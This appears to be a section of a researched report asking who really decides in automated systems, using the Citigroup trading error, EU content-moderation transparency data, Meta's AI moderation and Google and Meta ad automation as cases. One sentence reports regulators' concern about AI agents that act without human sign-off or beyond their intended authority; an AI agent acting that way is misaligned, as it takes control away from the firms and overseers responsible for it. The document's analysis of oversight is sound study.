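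A person made the original mistake at Citigroup. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The screen made the error harder to notice. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price of the index, about $7,684. Because the price feed was unavailable, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

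A pop-up then displayed the first 18 of 711 warnings. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. One soft block concerned the basket's total value but couldn't display the figure because it lacked market data. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion.

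The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the 349 orders, worth $248 billion. The other 291 went to an execution system, which rejected seven and passed the rest to an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. Automatic controls suspended another 242 orders after they had begun to trade. At 09:07 the trader who had entered the order noticed an unexpected position on another screen, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30, more than three minutes later.

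By then, about 14 minutes after the order went in, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. Other employees could have stopped the orders too. The team that normally monitored them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. It called other trading desks and checked news services to find out why the market was falling. A third team, whose monitoring system had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

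This episode gets two very different scores on the ten-level scale. In choosing the sale and its size, the trader did everything up to handing the job to the computer, which is level 1 in the 1978 wording. The algorithm timed the individual sales, which puts that decision near level 10. The less automated decision therefore caused the loss, and the algorithm worked as Citigroup expected.

Neither scheme includes the control that prevented most of the damage. The ten levels describe a computer that proposes or acts and a person who may be able to refuse. At Citigroup, the software refused what a person proposed. A hard block is a veto over the trader, held by whoever sets the threshold. ESMA's guidance reflects this. A block that the trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and any change to a hard block should involve the risk management and compliance functions.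 The guidance also recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as retyping the order's details.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important threshold, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. With the same control in London, the software would have cancelled the whole basket. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. At 5%, it would have suspended more of the orders.

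### What the levels leave out

Knight's failure began at a high level of automation and Citigroup's at a low one. In both cases, someone away from the trading screen could have prevented most of the loss by connecting or adding a limit. The level of automation doesn't indicate who that person was. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and regulators publish detailed orders about failures much more readily than about limits that worked. But the cases do show that people can still have power over a highly automated system, and that a low level of automation doesn't guarantee that someone is exercising sound judgement.

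Of the five authority questions, the levels help most with who may take or stop the action, and only for one order and one operator. They also show whether an operator gets a warning or a chance to object, but not whether the operator has enough time or understanding to use it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that at some firms even compliance staff, whose job is to challenge traders, had limited ability to do so because they lacked technical knowledge.

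How often human judgement changes the result depends on whether we count individual orders or changes of strategy. At the invented firm, the traders' responsibility score for individual orders is zero. But if the head of trading changes the strategy once a month, each change affects every order that follows.

Neither scheme records who set the goal and thresholds or who can change the arrangement, though a firm's own documents may. The FCA found that many firms kept detailed inventories showing what each algorithm was for, who owned it and who could operate it, and some also listed its risk limits. But some inventories did not name the approved operators, and some firms had not clearly defined who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. At such a firm, a supervisor could know the exact level of automation but not whom to ask for a lower limit.

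AI could make it harder to tell who authorises changes to a trading algorithm. ESMA warns that small recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Under RTS 6, a designated person must authorise a substantial update, but if a program adjusts itself in small steps, each step may be too small to require that person's approval. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component. It also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so most of the relevant duties still come from the trading rules.

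American supervisors have begun to address AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, includes a new section on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, FINRA is concerned about agents that act without human sign-off or go beyond their intended authority. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the controls that FINRA wants firms to consider, including procedures for a human in the loop, logs of what agents do and limits on their actions. A person can approve each trade if an agent places a few large ones a day, but if it sends 1,000 orders a second, the firm has to rely on the limits and on whoever sets them.

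## Who decides in content moderation?

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules, and the law, on what its users post. A platform can remove a post, show it to fewer people, attach a warning or suspend the account. Social media companies control posts much as trading firms control orders. Staff set rules and limits in advance, software applies them to millions of cases, and people look at only some of those cases individually. In the EU, platforms must publish a record of these decisions, including how far they automated each one. We can use these records to test whether the amount of automation shows who decides.

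### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose someone posts on a social network, "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my birthday cake." The network's policy forbids credible threats of violence, and its software estimates a 93% probability that the post breaks this policy. The software automatically removes posts that score above 95%. Posts that score from 40% to 95%, including this one, stay up and go into a queue for human reviewers. The table places each step on the four-stage model and the ten-level scale.

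| Step | What happens | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software scans new posts, and users report some | Information acquisition | Not covered |
| Scoring | Software estimates the probability that a post breaks the policy | Information analysis | Not covered |
| Score above 95% | Software removes the post and notifies its author | Decision selection and action implementation | 7 or 8 |
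| Score from 40% to 95% | Software suggests removal and carries it out if a reviewer agrees | Decision selection and action implementation | 5 |
| Score below 40% | The post stays up and no reviewer sees it | Decision selection | 8 |
| Appeal | The author complains and an employee reconsiders | Decision selection | 1 to 5, depending on the software's help |

The level of an automatic removal depends on who counts as "the person". The user whose content was removed is told afterwards, as at level 7. The network's staff can only look the removal up in a log, which is closer to level 8. The scale is defined for a single operator who supervises the computer and receives its messages, but in content moderation these two roles belong to different people with different interests.

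Real platforms describe similar arrangements. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, quote Facebook's explanation that AI typically removes or demotes a post when it is confident enough that the post breaks a rule. AI also selects posts for human review based on severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. At X, human reviewers check some of the posts that models flag, and software acts on others directly. When reviewers can't finish the queue, whoever decides how to weigh severity against virality also decides which posts get reviewed.

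### What EU platforms have to disclose

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement specifies the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to contest it. It must also disclose whether automated means detected the content and include "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision" (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*).

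Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The Commission's *API and Schema* lists two required fields on automation. One records whether detection was automated ("yes" or "no"), and the other records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

These fields resemble a small version of the four-stage model. The first roughly covers acquiring and analysing information, and the second covers choosing what to do. Keeping them separate lets a platform report that software found a post and a person decided what to do about it. But the middle value of the second field is vague. If a reviewer removes the birthday cake post, the network could enter "partially automated" because software recommended the removal, or "not automated" because the reviewer made the choice.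 Anything from level 2 to level 6 could arguably count as partial.

The database also omits most of the software's decisions. A post that scores 39% stays up without any statement, because Article 17 covers only restrictions.

Article 20 limits automation more directly. When a user complains about a decision, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (text in Prighter). This guarantees human involvement in appeals, but not necessarily a fresh look at the post, since an employee might spend five seconds confirming the software's recommendation. If courts read "solely" as the Court of Justice did for credit scores, such a brief check would probably not satisfy Article 20.

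### What the platforms report

The European Commission counts about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over a rolling period of 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. This average hides enormous differences. The newest large audit is by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, who analysed all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. These are the results for five of them:

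| Platform | Statements (millions) | What the platform reported |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 169.3 | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 | 99% partly automated, after detection without automation |
| Instagram | 53.2 | No fully automated decisions |
| X | 0.2 | Almost no automation at all |

The 2023 audit by Trujillo and colleagues covered 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days. YouTube reported automated detection with a non-automated decision in 51% of its statements, and LinkedIn did so in 64%. In another 28% of its statements, YouTube reported that both were automated. Snapchat reported no automation in 74% of its statements.

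Read literally, the table means that TikTok's software settles nine in ten cases and Facebook's settles none. Meta's transparency reports contradict this. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported automatically removing 46.7 million pieces of unpaid content from Facebook in about five months, or 94% of the total. That matches the database only if partly and fully automated decisions are counted together. The 2023 audit suggests that Meta may have chosen "partially" because its reviewers assess how accurate the automation is. But checking the software's accuracy is different from deciding about a post, because a reviewer who checks a sample may influence how the software treats future posts but does not decide what happens to posts outside the sample.

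X's entries are even harder to believe. It marked almost all its decisions as non-automated, yet recorded that it had acted on the day the content appeared. Its 2023 transparency report attributed 36.5% of its actions on content, and 74.3% of those on accounts, to automated means. TikTok, by contrast, reported more automation in the database, with automatic removal for 95% of non-advertising content compared with 45% in another document, although the periods only partly overlapped. By late 2025, TikTok's automated shares in the two sources were fairly consistent.

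New EU templates for transparency reports, which applied from July 2025, did not solve the problem. For the second half of that year, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, excluding those on advertising, but the database contained only 170,000 such actions. Trujillo and colleagues can show that such figures conflict, but they cannot determine which is correct or detect actions missing from both sources.

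Other audits reach broader conclusions that depend on the same labels. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across the EU and neighbouring countries. Drolsbach and Pröllochs also found that moderation was mostly automated in the database's first 60 days, with X as the main exception. Trujillo and colleagues note in their 2023 audit that TikTok supplied more than 60% of their data, so its practices heavily influenced their statistical model.

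*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covers shops and app stores as well as social media. Google Shopping supplied 52% of its sample of 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, so an overall share can change substantially when one company fills in the form differently.

The statements also contain little about how anyone reached a decision. Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping used one standard text to describe the facts in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok did so in 98.5%. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not contain the moderated content, so an outsider who found the statement about the birthday cake post could not judge whether the post was a threat. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found nothing in the database's format that would let a reader derive the decision again. The paper does not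 treat this as a defect, because the database exists to provide large-scale transparency and must exclude personal data.

### One threshold and fifty reviewers

Even perfectly accurate labels would not show who has authority. Suppose the invented network employs 50 reviewers, who each check 400 posts a day for 20 days a month, or 400,000 posts a month. They review a random fifth of the 2 million posts that enter the queue each month and remove about 280,000. The 1.6 million posts they don't review stay up. Software removes another million posts that score above 95%, so 78% of removals are automated.

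A manager lowers the threshold for automatic removal from 95% to 90%. Each month, about 600,000 posts that used to join the queue score between those values, and software now removes them all, including the post about the birthday cake. Reviewers used to see a fifth of these posts, or 120,000, and the other 480,000 stayed up. The manager's change therefore removes at least 480,000 more posts a month, which is more than the whole team checks.

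The automated share rises to 87%, assuming the reviewers now remove 240,000 posts because fewer of those left in the queue break the rules. But a wave of obvious spam could raise the share just as much without changing anyone's authority. If the number of posts scoring above 95% doubled to 2 million under the old threshold, the automated share would be 88%.

As with the aircraft alarm, changing the threshold also changes the relative weight given to each kind of error. A threshold of 95% implies that a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a missed violation, while 90% implies that it is nine times as bad. If the scores are accurate, about 8% of the newly removed posts, or 48,000 a month, did not break the policy. The manager may have lowered the threshold simply to shorten the queue, without considering these ratios.

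Lowering the threshold for flagging posts finds more violations but usually also catches more harmless posts. Platforms publish some figures on this balance. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags. For late 2025, Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall. These figures are hard to compare across platforms, since YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertising. They also don't show who chose the balance.

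### Reviewers, policy writers and appeal bodies

At least four groups share authority over the birthday cake post, and the automated share doesn't distinguish between them.

| Who | Power over this post | Power over other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Can keep or remove it, if it reaches them | Little, unless someone learns from their decisions |
| Policy writers | Usually never see it | Define what counts as a threat |
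| Threshold setters | Usually never see it | Determine which posts people get to judge |
| Appeal staff | Can restore it, if the author complains | Little, unless their reversals lead to changes |

Reviewers have formal authority over each post they open, but someone else wrote the policy they apply. The policy writers can change the result for every similar post without changing the share of decisions made by software. If they add a sentence that forbids threats made as jokes, reviewers and software may both start removing posts like this one.

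Most of the policy writers appear to work for the platforms. In the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, 99.8% of statements cited the platform's terms and 0.2% cited the law. But the second figure probably understates the law's influence. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law and their policies, they report only the breach of policy. A company may also have written a rule into its terms because a law required it.

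Users can learn the policy more easily than the threshold. Article 14 of the DSA, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, requires platforms to describe their moderation policies, procedures and tools in their terms, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. It doesn't specifically mention thresholds. A user could therefore know the exact wording of the rule on threats, and that software enforces it, without knowing that the network had begun to accept more wrongful removals.

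Appeal staff can overrule both the software and the first reviewer, but they usually have to apply the same policy. If the policy clearly forbids jokes about killing people, an employee who thinks the rule is silly may still have to uphold the removal. Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body outside the company under Article 21.

The DSA's fields help most with one of the five authority questions, who took the action, as long as the platform fills them in accurately. They don't cover how much time a reviewer had, how often reviewers disagreed with the software, who set the threshold, or who can change it.

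### When a language model reads the policy

Moderation software has often relied on classifiers, programs that learn how to sort posts by training on examples people have labelled. When a company changes its policy, it may need to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead take the written policy and a post as input and judge whether the post breaks the policy. It can also give a reason, as a human reviewer would. These abilities let it take over cases that used to go to the queue for human review.

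Meta has publicly moved furthest toward automating content moderation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's account of a March 2026 announcement that Meta was introducing "more advanced AI systems" to moderate its apps. In June, the company said that AI did half of its content review and that this share would grow by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta aimed to have language models take over more than 90% of the review work for specific formats, which is a narrower goal than replacing 90% of all reviewers.

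If a model judges the birthday cake post and removes it without a reviewer, the task moves from level 5 to level 7 or 8, and the platform should report the decision as fully automated. But the same people may still write the policy and set the thresholds, with the same powers as before.

It is harder to tell who now interprets the rule. The phrase "credible threat" doesn't settle every case, so reviewers had to decide whether a joke about cake was credible. Fifty reviewers might have disagreed with each other, and some might have told the policy team that the rule produced absurd results. A model can apply one reading to every post. If that reading is wrong, it is wrong for all similar posts, and fewer people can notice the mistake.

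This arrangement could give the policy writers more authority, because they can reword the rule and apply it immediately without persuading or retraining reviewers. But that depends on how closely the model follows the text. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. That model may have learned the habits of former reviewers as well as the current policy, so those reviewers could still influence how it treats jokes.

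A company could test this by changing one sentence of the policy and running the model again on a thousand old posts. Suppose the new sentence forbids all threats, even obvious jokes, and the old posts include 100 such jokes that the model had left up. If the model now removes 95 of them, the policy writers have a great deal of control over how it interprets the policy. If it removes only ten, its training mostly determines that interpretation. The company would also need to check whether any of the other 900 results had changed without good reason.

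Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the new systems work. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. One employee called human reviewers essential for nuanced decisions and policy decisions. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations.

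Both accounts could be accurate, because results can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. Measuring a mistake rate also requires a correct answer for each test post. Whoever supplies those answers has authority over what the rule means, since Meta could use them to decide whether the model is good enough to replace a reviewer. If a small policy team supplies them, that team interprets the rule in place of many reviewers. If they come from past reviewers' decisions, the model is scored as correct when it repeats those reviewers' judgements, including their errors.

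People keep a role in appeals, which the DSA requires in the EU. A Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), says that human reviewers usually handle appeals at Meta. But they see only the posts that someone complains about. At the invented network, if users appeal 2% of the 48,000 wrongful removals and the staff restore every appealed post, 960 posts return and 47,040 stay down. The staff's reading of the policy can help users who did not appeal only if someone with change authority uses the reversals to correct the model, the threshold or the rule.

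## Who decides in online advertising?

Advertising pays for most popular online services, including the social networks that moderate posts. Advertisers used to choose who would see an ad, what it would say and how much to bid for each click, and the platform's software delivered it. Software now makes many of those choices too. Advertisers rely on software owned by the company selling the ads, whereas the clerk's payment software belonged to the clerk's employer.

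### From a search to an ad

Suppose an online shop sells garden tools, and someone searches Google for "pruning shears". Google's system finds all the ads whose keywords match the search, drops those that aren't eligible, such as ads aimed at another country, and ranks the rest. It runs this auction for every search, and separately for each place on the page where ads can appear. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Google also considers the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the searcher's location and device, and the likely effect of extras such as a phone number.

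With manual bidding, the shop tells Google the most it will pay for a click, and often pays less. With automated bidding, the shop states a goal and the system sets the bids. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* describes a version in which the advertiser enters the average amount it wants to pay for a conversion, meaning a sale or another action it values. Suppose the shop will pay $40 per sale, and the system predicts a 2% chance that this searcher will buy something after clicking. In the simplest form of the calculation, the bid for the click is

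target × predicted chance of a sale = $40 × 0.02 = $0.80.

The bid would be $2 for a searcher with a 5% chance of buying and $0.20 for one with a 0.5% chance. Real bids may differ, because the system aims for an average of $40 over many sales and the winner often pays less than it bid.

The shop sets one number, and Google supplies the prediction and every bid. In the four-stage model, the prediction belongs to information analysis and the bid to decision selection. The system is near the top of the ten-level scale for decision selection because the shop never sees a bid before the auction. If the true chance of a sale is 1% instead of the predicted 2%, the shop may pay up to $80 per sale, and it finds out only when its average cost rises. The shop can cap bids in some campaigns, but Google advises against this because a cap restricts the system.

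On Meta's platforms, the advertiser's offer is only one part of the calculation. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks competing ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is how likely the viewer is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose the shop bids $0.80 per click, the estimated rate is 2%, and the quality score is worth $2 per thousand views. The shop's total per thousand views is $16 + $2 = $18. A rival with the same rate bids $0.70, but its quality score is worth $5, so it wins with a total of $14 + $5 = $19. Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities, including the bid, and advertisers can't see them.

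The platform can also change what the advertiser's one number does. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* announced a new rule, starting 17 August 2026, for campaigns limited by their budget. Some of these campaigns had been getting sales for much less than their target. In Google's example, a campaign with a $10 target had been paying $5 per sale, and under the new rule it would pay closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. On a budget of $1,000, that could mean 100 sales instead of 200. Google said the change would make results more predictable when advertisers raised their budgets, and it offered a tool for adjusting targets beforehand. Google did not alter anyone's target, but an advertiser who had entered $10 as the most it was willing to pay per sale would have to enter a lower number to get the same result.

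### What passes to the system in Performance Max

Google's Performance Max automates much more than bidding. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser supplies a budget, business goals and the conversions it wants to measure, and Google's AI finds potential customers and selects an ad and a bid for each. The table compares this with a traditional search campaign.

| Choice | Keywords and manual bids | Performance Max |
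|---|---|---|
| Who sees the ad | People who search for the advertiser's keywords | People the system expects to buy |
| Where it appears | Mainly search results | Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other Google channels |
| Bids | Advertiser sets a maximum per click | System sets each one |
| Budget | Advertiser sets it for the search campaign | Advertiser sets the total, and the system divides it between channels |
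| Text and images | Advertiser supplies them | System combines the advertiser's material and can generate more |
| Landing page | Advertiser picks it | System can substitute another page if the advertiser allows it |

An advertiser can still describe the people it wants to reach, for instance by uploading a list of past customers. But Google's *About audience signals for Performance Max campaigns* calls such lists suggestions, and the system may show the ads to other people who seem likely to buy.

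The system also divides the credit for each sale among the ads that the customer saw. Suppose the garden shop spends $4,000 on ads and the system credits them with 100 sales, which meets the target of $40 per sale. If 30 of those customers would have bought the shears anyway, each additional sale cost about $57. The shop would need its own experiment to find this out, such as switching the ads off in some regions.

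Meta's similar set of tools, Advantage+, covers audiences, placements, budgets and the content of ads. Doxa Digital's *Google Ads Update February 2026* (2026) compares it with a change to Google's lookalike segments, groups of people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. In March 2026, Google began treating these segments in one type of campaign as suggestions instead of limits, unless the advertiser opted out.

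Advertisers do keep some powers. Google's *Search targeting & controls for Performance Max* distinguishes tools that guide the system from tools that set firm boundaries. Listing "gardening gifts" as a search theme only guides the system, whereas excluding the word "free" works as a veto. These are the main things an advertiser can do:

- It can fix the total budget, the goal and the target cost, and decide whether Google may write text or substitute landing pages.
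- It can exclude search terms, brands and pages of its own website. Google also applies a brand exclusion to common misspellings and related brands. Advertisers can exclude unsuitable content on websites and in videos too, but Google doesn't guarantee that it will catch everything related.
- It can inspect results by channel, and see some of the sites and videos where its ads appeared.

Advertisers can now see more about where their Performance Max ads appear. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Now Shows PMax Placement Report Details* (2026) says that the placement report, which had always been empty for Performance Max, began showing data that February. Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* adds that these reports leave out search results and that some sites hide their names. Google recommends them for spotting unsuitable sites, not for judging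 performance. An advertiser can therefore see that its ad appeared beside an offensive video, but can't learn from the report why the system preferred one viewer to another.

### Recommendations that apply themselves

Google also recommends changes to campaigns, such as new keywords, and can apply them automatically. According to Google's *About applying recommendations automatically*, the advertiser has to turn this feature on and select the types of change it will allow. The advertiser can then see in a queue which changes will run on a given day, and can dismiss any of them. The changes can't raise the budget, but the advertiser can choose to let Google adjust the target cost per sale, which is the one number that automated bidding had left to the advertiser.

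Advertisers can dismiss a change before it runs, which puts this feature at level 6 of the ten-level scale. Notice is closer to level 8, because advertisers have to check for changes themselves. According to Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations*, they get a weekly email summary only if they have switched on the relevant notifications. The account's history also records which user turned the feature on, which can matter if an agency runs the account for a client who never agreed to the feature.

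Suppose the shop's owner checks the queue one day a week and would refuse half of the changes. The owner would miss six queues in seven, so about 86% of the changes would get no response, and the system would make about 93% of them. If each change needed approval and lapsed at the end of the day, the system would make about 7%. Even an explicit refusal may not last. According to Google's *Apply or dismiss recommendations*, an advertiser who dismisses a recommendation for the whole account may see it again after a period that Google sets.

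Microsoft's version from 2021 is a clearer example of level 6. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Automated & Auto-Applied Ad Suggestions* (2021) reports that Microsoft suggested new ads, gave advertisers 14 days to review them, and then enabled any they had not rejected. Whether advertisers received email notices depended on their preferences, so some may not have known that the 14 days had begun.

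### Does a default with an opt-out count as consent?

An advertiser who turns on automatic recommendations agrees in advance to certain types of change. In September 2026, Google instead made a change that took effect unless advertisers acted to avoid it. Ervin (2026) announced in *We’re upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* that campaigns with certain older features would move automatically to AI Max, a set of tools that can match ads to more searches, write ad text and choose landing pages.

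The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that Google emailed the affected advertisers on 5 August, less than four weeks before the upgrades began. Some of them had previously let Google write headlines and descriptions, and the upgrade also let Google show their ads for a wider range of searches unless they switched that off. Advertisers could avoid the automatic upgrade by turning off the old features or by adopting AI Max themselves, but they couldn't keep the old features as they were.

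There is a reasonable case for treating the advertisers' silence as consent. Google had announced the change in April, the advertisers were businesses that should read notices from a major supplier, and they could switch off the wider matching afterwards. Some accounts also have no active manager, so requiring a reply from every advertiser might have kept outdated features running for years.

The number of people who don't object is poor evidence of how many agree. Suppose a platform notifies 1,000 advertisers of a change that will apply unless they opt out. If 200 of them would refuse when asked directly, and 30% of advertisers read the notice in time, whatever their opinion, then 60 opt out. The platform can report that 94% accepted the change, although 140 of those 940 advertisers would have refused if asked.

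Consent also depends on the alternatives. An advertiser who refused AI Max also lost the older feature, and PPC Land reports that Google's new AI search ad formats require either AI Max or Performance Max. A well-informed advertiser might not have agreed. Google reported 7% more conversions, or conversion value, with all of AI Max's tools than with its search matching alone. An analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns found that AI Max produced about 35% less revenue per dollar spent than traditional keyword matching. Both results could be correct, since Google's figure excludes retailers and is based on a different comparison.

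Google may proceed if an advertiser stays silent under these conditions, but that silence is weak evidence that the advertiser made a decision. It would be better evidence if advertisers could have kept the old arrangement without any disadvantage and most of them had read the notice. Advertisers did have some influence as a group, though one advertiser's opt-out would not have changed Google's schedule. After advertisers asked for more time, Google postponed the upgrade of Dynamic Search Ads, which generate headlines from an advertiser's website, until February 2027.

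### Audiences that nobody specified

Automated delivery affects viewers as well as advertisers. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to find out who would see them when the advertiser did not ask for a particular group. They kept the targeting the same and varied one thing at a time.

Varying only an ad's daily budget, from $1 to $50, changed its audience from over 55% men on very low budgets to under 45% men on high ones. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women are more expensive to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions to show them ads.

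The image mattered even more. To rule out viewers' reactions as the cause, Ali and colleagues made some images 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were open to all adult users in the United States, those with images stereotypically of interest to men reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for images stereotypically of interest to women. The visible and invisible versions reached similar audiences, which strongly suggests that Facebook's software classified the images itself.

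Ali and colleagues then advertised 11 kinds of job. Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so they used North Carolina voter records to build an audience whose Black and white members lived in different regions, which let them infer race from location. At the extremes, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. These figures cover a small set of ads on Facebook in 2019, not job advertising in general.

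Ali and colleagues decided who was eligible to see the lumber ads and told Facebook to aim for clicks, but they did not ask for an audience of 90% men. Facebook's software estimated who would respond, and other advertisers' bids made some viewers more expensive, so nobody at Facebook needed to choose men either. But people at Facebook had decided to rank ads partly by predicted response, and they could change that rule. An advertiser could change only the ad, the budget or the targeting.

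The American government later made Meta change how it delivered housing ads. Under a June 2022 settlement, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly relate to protected characteristics, according to the Justice Department. Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares an ad's actual audience with the people eligible to see it. In January 2023, the department announced that the two sides had agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

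The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's expected and actual share of the views. If men and women were each expected to receive 50% of an ad's views, but men received 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Of the housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% had to stay within the same limit by estimated race. To meet these targets, Meta's system raises or lowers the bids it makes for the advertiser.

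Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to activate the system. None of the ads were for housing, because an unlabelled housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across all 36 pairs, it reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. Meta did not report these adjustments to the advertisers who paid for them. The researchers also tested another method, splitting the budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense came from Meta's design.

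Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets, but it appeared to have much less effect there. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

The choice of measure also gave Meta some discretion. The settlement counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no gender variance. It also gives equal weight to every ad above the minimum number of views. In a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the race target would let Meta leave out the largest 19% of ads, which could exempt 79% of all views. They found no evidence that Meta does this, but the external reviewer relies on Meta's data and doesn't check for it. *Auditing for Racial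 Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, a 2024 audit, also notes that outside auditors have only the platform's aggregated reports on who saw an ad.

### Several parties with different goals

The ten-level scale and the four-stage model assume one person and one machine, which is their main weakness when applied to advertising. When the garden shop switches from manual bids to Performance Max, its bidding moves from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Much of the shop's authority went to people at Google, although the score makes it look as if it went to the software. Those people decide what the software aims for, which settings are on by default and what advertisers can see. They could change how a $10 target worked, and postpone an upgrade when enough customers complained.

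People can more safely leave decisions to someone who shares their interests, but the shop's and Google's interests only partly overlap. Both want the ads to produce sales, because otherwise the shop will stop advertising. But the shop wants to pay as little as possible for each sale, and Google earns its money from what the shop spends. A high level of automation could serve the shop well or badly, depending on how Google balances those interests.

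Neither scheme includes the viewer. People can ignore an ad they see, but a woman who would have applied for the lumber job may never learn that the ad existed, so she has nothing to refuse or complain about. A regulator can act for her, as the Justice Department did for people looking for housing, which gives it some authority over delivery even though it doesn't operate the software.

Even the platform's managers don't choose who sees each ad. Google's managers can tell the system to look for likely buyers, but the system learns who those buyers are from past behaviour. The managers might not be able to explain why it bid $2 for one gardener and $0.20 for another, although they could change the goal for both.

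## Where do the schemes break down for learned systems?

Google's bidding software is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, not from handwritten rules. The building firm's finance manager could read and edit the one-line oldest-first rule, but nobody can edit a learned system that way, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Most of the evidence below comes from recommenders, the programs that choose which videos, posts or songs to show each user, because several companies have published detailed accounts of theirs.

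### One model in place of several stages

The four-stage model requires us to find where analysis ends and decision begins. This is fairly easy in older recommenders. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a cascade of three steps. The first retrieves videos that might interest the user, the second removes some of them, and the third ranks the rest. An engineer can inspect the list between two steps and see which videos the system has dropped.

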